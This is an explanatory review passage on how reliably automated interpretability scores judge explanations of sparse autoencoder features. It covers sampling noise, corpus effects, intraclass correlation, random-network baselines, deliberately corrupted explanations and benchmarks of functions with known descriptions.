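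Copied marks, like random ones, would seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. A language model could write near misses, but its style might reveal which passages are non-activating. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone when language models wrote the hypotheses, as they could when people did.

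### Do the clues change which features score best?

The clues could raise scores without changing how features rank. To test this, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for the same 49 features on the stored passages and on the new ones. The average fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the features scored lower. The new passages are also longer and a larger share of them are non-activating, which may explain some of the drop.

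The features ranked fairly similarly in the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Jev's scores on the stored passages also had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the centre rule's scores, so features with more sharply centred activations tended to do better. Chen had decided before the comparison to call the clue harmful only if the stored-passage scores followed the centre rule significantly more closely than they followed the scores on the new passages, which they did not.

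The test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial scores that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only once the centre clue had a weight of 0.6, and reliably only from 0.7. It also covered one judge and one SAE, and it used simulation scores, so it doesn't show whether the clues in fuzzing change which features score highest.

The clues could also change which explanation of a feature scores best. Most of the 49 features have two explanations on Neuronpedia, and a few have three or four. For 36 of them, the same explanation scored best on both sets of passages. But when Chen split a single set in half, the best explanation differed between the halves almost as often as it did between the two sets. With about ten new passages per feature, chance alone could account for the changes.

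## How much scores change with the corpus, the sample and the wording

A score based on about ten passages per feature depends partly on which passages are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this effect by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It concluded that choices such as the corpus and the sample of passages affect scores more than the SAE's design does, which would cast doubt on many published comparisons of SAEs. The results support part of this conclusion. A single feature's score is unreliable with so few passages, but averages over many features can be much more reliable.

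### What the experiments changed

The experiments used two subject models, the small research model Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model fifty times its size. For each model, the researchers aimed to score about 250 features from one SAE, using passages of 32 tokens. In the standard procedure, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation from the ten passages that activated a feature most. It then judged the explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the FADE score for whether strong activations occur only on text that fits the explanation. The researchers varied four things:

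- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text the SAEs had learned from), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw, with five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated a feature most
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation tested on the same passages as the original

For comparison, they also scored standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller subsets of the features must also be able to rebuild the layer's activations.

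### A stable average can hide reshuffled features

Suppose four features get the scores in the first column below. A second draw could go either of two ways.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw, order mostly kept | Second draw, order reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.6 every time, but in the last column the two best features have become the two worst. The intraclass correlation (ICC) detects this:

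ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from draw to draw. With k draws, the usual estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / [B + (k − 1) × W]

where W is the average variance of a feature's scores across draws, and B is k times the variance of the features' average scores. The ICC is 0.85 if the order is mostly kept and −0.74 if it is reshuffled. The estimate can be negative because it subtracts the differences between features that noise alone would produce. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* treats values below 0.5 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, add that whether a value is good enough depends on what the measurement is for.

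The second statistic, top-k overlap, compares only the k highest-scoring features from each of two draws. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For N features, the overlap expected by chance is about k / (2N − k). The lift is the observed overlap divided by this value, so a lift of 1 is what chance would give. With 250 features and k = 10, one shared feature gives a lift of 2.6, and identical sets give 49.

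### New wording matters less than new passages

The table gives the ICC for each kind of change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
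| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how an explanation is phrased. Because Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, the researchers repeated the test on Pythia with paraphrases written by GPT-4o-mini. The intraclass correlation stayed high for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) but fell to 0.46 for purity.

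Detection was the steadiest score overall, though not across draws. Its top-ten lists changed more than you would expect from its ICC. When the explainer changed, detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Purity had a lower ICC, 0.48, but its lists shared six. Detection scores here move in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tied for a place in the top ten.

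Fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of change, even though it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. This is probably because fuzzing barely worked in this experiment. Average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. If nearly every feature scores about 0.5, there are few real differences between features for the ICC to measure. The result is therefore evidence against this version of the test more than against fuzzing in general.

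### Are ten passages too few?

Average simulation scores differed between draws by more than chance can explain. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and followed almost the same pattern for Apertus, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Over more than 150 features, lucky and unlucky selections should mostly cancel out, giving each draw nearly the same average. The draws may have differed because the code picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages, much as Neuronpedia's fuzzing code marks the same positions in every non-activating passage.

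Liljequist and colleagues warn that the version of the ICC used for the draws is misleading when repeated measurements differ systematically. Simulation scores were unreliable across draws even with these systematic shifts removed. A rough correction using the reported averages and standard deviations gives an ICC for simulation of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Top-ten overlap, which is unaffected by a shift common to all features, was also no better than chance.

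Small samples explain much of this. The judge gave only one number per passage, so each correlation is computed from very few numbers. Even if predictions had nothing to do with the true activations, the correlation would vary between features with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n passages, which is 0.33 for ten passages and 0.23 for twenty. The observed standard deviations within Pythia's draws were 0.21 to 0.35, so chance could account for most of the differences between features. For one Pythia feature, three draws gave the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01 and a detection score of 0.65 each time.

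Detection used up to ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so a single answer could change a score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features within a draw was also only about 0.05, so one or two answers could reorder the features. Detection can therefore have a low ICC even when scores change little.

More passages should help. If the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

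m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Detection would need about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus to reach 0.75, or roughly 280 and 800 passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature in their main comparisons, and SAEBench uses 14. Rare features may not have enough activating text to test with this many passages. Only 143 of the 258 Pythia features active in the Pile sample had at least ten activating passages.

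### Different corpora, different meanings

A feature may really behave differently on code and on prose, so a low ICC across corpora is not necessarily a measurement error. One Pythia feature's explanations were about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but about computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that the feature represents a broader concept of infection.

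*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that such specialisation cannot explain why scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, since both are general text. But the Pile also includes academic papers and code. Changing the corpus also changes the passages sampled, which might explain the disagreement by itself. Except in fuzzing, scores agreed about as well between corpora as between samples from a single corpus, or better. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require scoring each feature on two samples from each corpus and checking whether scores agree more within a corpus than between corpora.

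Earlier evidence suggests that the corpus can change what a neuron seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's sentence embedding as a neuron and read the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four corpora. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events, and in novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these corpora could have confidently written an explanation that didn't fit the others.

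Two annotators agreed that 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons contained a pattern, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the corpora, which occupy such separate regions of BERT's embedding space that a simple classifier could tell them apart. Nearby sentences in that space also tend to be alike, so the most extreme sentences in a corpus can share a theme that has little to do with the direction. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

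In a single corpus, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. About 2% of pairs showed such a pattern in all four corpora.

In BERT's embedding, unlike in an SAE layer, every sentence has a value for every neuron, so there is always a top ten to interpret. But SAE features can show a similar problem. One Apertus feature had explanations about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. Its simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82, and a reader could not have told from any of them that the explanation might not apply to other corpora. The explanations' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, so a high value on that measure doesn't show that explanations agree either.

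### Pipeline choices against architecture

The researchers estimated how much each of the five factors contributed to the variance in scores. Corpus and draw together accounted for 85% to 88% of the variance in simulation and purity scores. Architecture accounted for 3% or less, except in detection on Apertus, where the figure is 11% in the paper's main text and 15% in its detailed results.

These percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the differences between features and show only how the five factors compare. They also seem to treat architecture differently from the other factors. A feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so architecture can only change the average score, while the percentages for the other factors apparently include changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the average. Comparisons of SAEs usually report averages, and the ranges for Pythia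 show that the effects of architecture and the other factors on the average differ much less.

| Range of average scores | Four corpora | Five draws | Three architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.567 to 0.705 | −0.124 to 0.522 | 0.602 to 0.756 |
| Detection | 0.655 to 0.688 | 0.611 to 0.629 | 0.657 to 0.678 |
| Fuzzing | 0.533 to 0.572 | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.545 to 0.554 |
| Purity | 0.621 to 0.628 | 0.302 to 0.623 | 0.613 to 0.633 |

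Changing the corpus and changing the architecture moved the average detection score by similar amounts, although corpus accounted for an estimated 60% of the variance and architecture for 1%. The sample drawn affected simulation and purity scores far more than architecture did, but much of that effect came from the unexplained shifts.

The architecture results are hard to interpret. On Pythia, the standard SAE scored clearly higher than the Matryoshka SAE on simulation but about the same on fuzzing. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. But in the comparison of explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE also averaged 0.62, with the same corpus, explainer and judge. Even the largest difference between architectures may therefore be due to which features were tested.

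### What this means for published comparisons

Averages over many features can be very repeatable if the procedure stays the same. Chanin ran SAEBench's interpretability test five times on one SAE, with 1,000 randomly chosen features each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.004, which fell to 0.002 when every run used the same features. Chanin's average for another SAE was within 0.008 of the value SAEBench's developers had published, which suggests that different groups can compare results if they share code and settings.

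For the first SAE, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different, and many design changes may have smaller effects. Among four deliberately different SAEs, the spread in average scores was only 1.8 times the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one training run, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error. Among four similar Matryoshka SAEs, design accounted for 16% of the variance in the score, and training seeds and checkpoints accounted for the rest.

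Comparisons between papers are riskier because even papers that share a benchmark can use different tests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used SAEBench's scoring pipeline with Qwen3-32B as both explainer and judge. It lists 14 test passages per feature: two with top activations, ten sampled from the other activations and two random. SAEBench's usual test has two sampled passages and ten random ones, so it favours a judge that tends to answer "no". On the test as listed, a judge that always answered "yes" would get about 86% right. The list may contain a mistake, but a reader cannot compare the scores without knowing whether it does.

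*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a reporting checklist to prevent such problems:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw stated as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

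The judge model and the choice of non-activating passages can also change scores substantially. The researchers kept the judge fixed, so they could not measure its effect.

They also propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference between SAEs. The user repeats the scoring several times while changing a single factor, preferably the draw because that takes the fewest resources, and then calculates the ICC and the top-k lift. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. The lift threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.6, so someone choosing features to steer a model with should require much more overlap. The ICC threshold can be too strict for comparing averages, because a thousand noisy feature scores can still give a precise mean.

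## Control tests with random networks, wrong explanations and known answers

A repeatable score can still be high for the wrong reason. To check for this, researchers test scoring methods on cases where they already know what the result should be, including random networks, explanations altered to be wrong, and artificial functions with a known description.

### Networks that have learned nothing

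A language model starts out with random weights. If explanation scores measured what a model has learned, features from a random network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

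- the trained model
- the untrained model, with the weights it had before seeing any text
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the trained values in each weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

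Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. The noise control scored close to chance. The random networks scored worse than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the results overlapped in the largest model. Detection and SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

The noise control helps to rule out the possibility that the high scores came from the position of the marks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that this position can give away the answer in fuzzing items made with EleutherAI's code, which Heap and colleagues also used. A judge that relied on it should have done well on the control too.

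The overlap does not rule out a modest advantage for the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. Heap and colleagues sampled only a hundred features per SAE, and they measured the variation between random seeds only for the smallest model.

### Features that follow a single token

A random network still gives the same token the same embedding every time, and its layers transform that vector without erasing it. Suppose the embeddings are already sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero activations. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

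Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed but z has not, so an SAE can still recover z. In the noise control, a token has a different vector each time it appears, so there is no such pattern to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial networks that random layers can make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

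Many of the resulting features respond to a single token. In the published samples from the largest model, one feature in the untrained network had all its strongest activations on "trainers", and another had all of its strongest on "papers". A feature in a re-randomised network responded to the fragment "lat" in "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov. A feature in the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. Features like the first two are easy to explain, and a judge can easily check whether a marked word is "papers".

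To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens:

H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

Here qₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, over the passages shown to the explainer. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way.

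High entropy alone is not evidence that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had the highest entropy of all, so entropy has to be read together with the explanation scores. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. The trained network also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations, as one would expect of a feature for a concept.

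Low entropy does not prove that a feature is simple either. The "stop" feature is active on only one token, so its entropy is 0, but its activation depends on whether "don't" or "won't" comes before that token. A feature that is active on every "stop" also has an entropy of 0. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary, and it would not detect what a trained network has learned about the contexts of a single word.

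### The earlier one-layer experiment

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which automated scores separated the trained network from the random one. But according to the 2023 paper's appendix, the random network's features had the higher median score when Claude predicted activations from explanations.

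The reason was again single-token features, which Bricken and colleagues defined as those whose activation peaked on the same token in all 20 of their top examples. The random network had more of these features, and they stayed specific to their token even at weak activations. Among the remaining features, the trained network's scored higher than the random network's, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

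The average score can therefore be higher for the random network even if the trained one has better features of every kind except single-token features. Suppose single-token features score 0.9 in both networks, and other features score 0.5 in the trained network and 0.3 in the random one. If 20% of the trained network's features and 60% of the random network's are single-token, the trained network averages 0.58 and the random one 0.66.

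Two other tests did favour the trained network. In one, Claude used the explanation to predict which tokens a feature would promote. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's features and 0.5, or chance, for the random network's. In the other, a person rated the features, partly on whether their effect on the output made sense. Bricken and colleagues gave the control random output weights, which have no sensible effect to describe, so both results follow largely from how they built it. The results show that a test of outputs can tell the two networks apart, but not that every feature in the trained network is meaningful.

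### Random parts inside the SAE

A different control keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the decoder directions or the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, at random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

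GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features per SAE for Gemma 2 2B and judged the explanations by detection on 50 activating and 50 random passages. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Soft-frozen SAEs also matched ordinary ones on a test of editing facts in the model.

The soft-frozen SAE is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore bring a soft-frozen direction quite close to a meaningful one. The encoder is also free to learn, and detection depends on when a feature is active, not on what its decoder adds.

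The frozen encoder is the better control for an explanation score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still more than one might expect from random activation patterns, but it does not support the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability.

### Explanations altered to be wrong

One way to test whether a score penalises bad explanations is to damage a good explanation and check whether its score falls. Shuffling explanations between features is a crude version of this test, since almost any score should be lower for an explanation that belongs to another feature. Oikarinen and colleagues made smaller changes. They represented an explanation as a list of labels marking which inputs it covers, and altered the list in two ways. Their missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the explanation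 too narrow. The extra labels test, which earlier showed that top-and-random samples favour broad explanations, adds as many random wrong labels as there were correct ones.

The table shows the percentage of neurons in image and language models whose score fell by at least 0.001 after each change. A statistic passes if this percentage is above 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts.

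| Statistic | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Result | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fails | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fails | 0.77 |
| Difference in average activation, much as in SASC | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails | 0.70 |
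| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | Fails | 0.09 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fails | 0.66 |
| Pearson correlation, whole dataset | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes | 0.84 |

Most of the failures happen because neurons and features are rarely active. Take an explanation that matches a feature exactly, where the feature is active on a share p of inputs. After the labels are doubled,

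balanced accuracy = 1 − p / [2 × (1 − p)]

F1 = ⅔

For a feature active on 0.01% of inputs, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.00005, while F1 falls by a third. Adding more activating passages to the sample, as detection does, would not help, because the wrong labels are all on non-activating inputs and would still be just as rare among them.

For the last column, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons that each stand for a known class, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Pearson correlation did best when computed over the whole dataset, but it did worse than plain accuracy when computed on a top-and-random sample.

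These tests change labels at random, but a real explanation that is too broad usually covers related things, as "animal" does for a neuron that responds to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used such broader categories instead of random labels. The tests don't involve a judge, so a statistic that passes can still give a bad score if the judge misapplies the explanation. Such a statistic also needs labels for a large, representative set of inputs. Getting these from a language model judge brings back the cost that top-and-random sampling was meant to avoid.

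### Functions with a known description

Final-layer neurons are unusual in having a known meaning. For most neurons and features, a poor score could mean that the explainer failed or that the feature has no clear meaning to explain. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, therefore suggested artificial datasets. They would show how well a method works when there is definitely something to explain, and how its performance depends on the complexity of the correct explanation.

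Bills and colleagues had already written 19 puzzles about artificial neurons, and Singh and colleagues had built 54 text modules. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, went further, with more than 2,000 functions. Half operate on numbers and most of the rest on strings of letters. The ones most like neurons are synthetic modules run by Vicuna-13B, an open language model. Vicuna receives a hidden concept, such as road transport, and a word, and has to answer 1 if they are related and 0 if not. The module's output is

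s = P(1) / [P(0) + P(1)]

where P(1) and P(0) are Vicuna's probabilities for the two answers. As a check, people listed words related to each of 140 concepts. These words had an average output of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words listed for other concepts. The modules therefore follow their descriptions well, though not perfectly.

In one published run, GPT-4 had to work out a module's concept by testing words on it. "Car" and "bus" gave outputs of about 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost 0. GPT-4 concluded that the module responded to ground transportation vehicles. The true concept was road transport, so the explanation was slightly too broad, as the low output for "train" had already shown.

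Schwettmann and colleagues scored explanations of the modules with "unit tests", in which a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna picks which of three inputs fits the explanation. If the explanation is Greek mythology, for example, the inputs could be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives GPT-4's success rates on modules that detect concepts and on modules that apply a factual relation, such as country to capital.

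| What GPT-4 could do | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose its own inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Read the outputs for a fixed set of inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Start from the fixed set, then choose its own | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The fixed set contained two related inputs and eight unrelated ones. Without it, GPT-4 tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a module that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Much of its trouble with concepts therefore came from having to find an input that produced a response. The usual procedure for neurons and features avoids this problem because the explainer starts with passages that activate them.

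Even when the correct answer is known, researchers still have to choose how to score an explanation. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions had a success rate of 0.82 in the unit tests, but its code for the same functions had a success rate of only 0.23 because it had to reproduce the output exactly. The unit tests also take their wrong options from other functions, much as detection takes its negatives from random text. The incorrect description "ground transportation" would pass easily against "skiing" and "GPU", and only an option such as "train" would expose the error.

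Some relation modules have an exception built in, such as one that names the capital of every country outside South America. Only two of the ten test items come from the exception, so an explanation that leaves it out can still get the other eight right. Overall, Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 is now an old model, so that figure is weak evidence about current explainers, but the unit tests are lenient whichever model writes the explanations.

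### Are the scores measuring the wrong thing?

One response to the random-network results is that explanation scores measure the wrong thing. People use them to argue that SAEs have found the concepts a model works with, but a score that is as high for an untrained network as for a trained one cannot support that argument. Korznikov and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

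The other response is that the scores were never meant to test learning. The feature in the untrained network responds to "papers", so an explanation that names the word is correct and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They say an SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They object to treating a high average score as proof of learned computation.

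The first response seems right about comparisons that use an average score as evidence of what a model has learned, and the second seems right about single explanations. Neither excuses the failures that Oikarinen and colleagues found. Their tests deliberately make the explanation wrong, so a score that does not fall has failed at the narrower task of checking whether a text fits a feature.

The two problems can also combine. Suppose a feature in a trained network activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a feature in a random network activates on every "stop", and both have the explanation "the word 'stop'". Fuzzing with randomly placed marks would give both a high score, although the explanation is correct only for the random network's feature. Harder negatives would lower the trained network's score but not the random network's. A stricter test of explanations could therefore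 make the random network look more interpretable than the trained one.

For this reason, the random-network baseline that Heap and colleagues recommend works best if the comparison also accounts for how simple the features are. One could compare features with similar token entropy, or subtract the score of an explanation that only names the feature's most common token. Subtracting that score would leave an explanation of the "papers" feature with no credit, but an accurate explanation of the "don't stop" feature would keep some as long as the test included a phrase like "bus stop".
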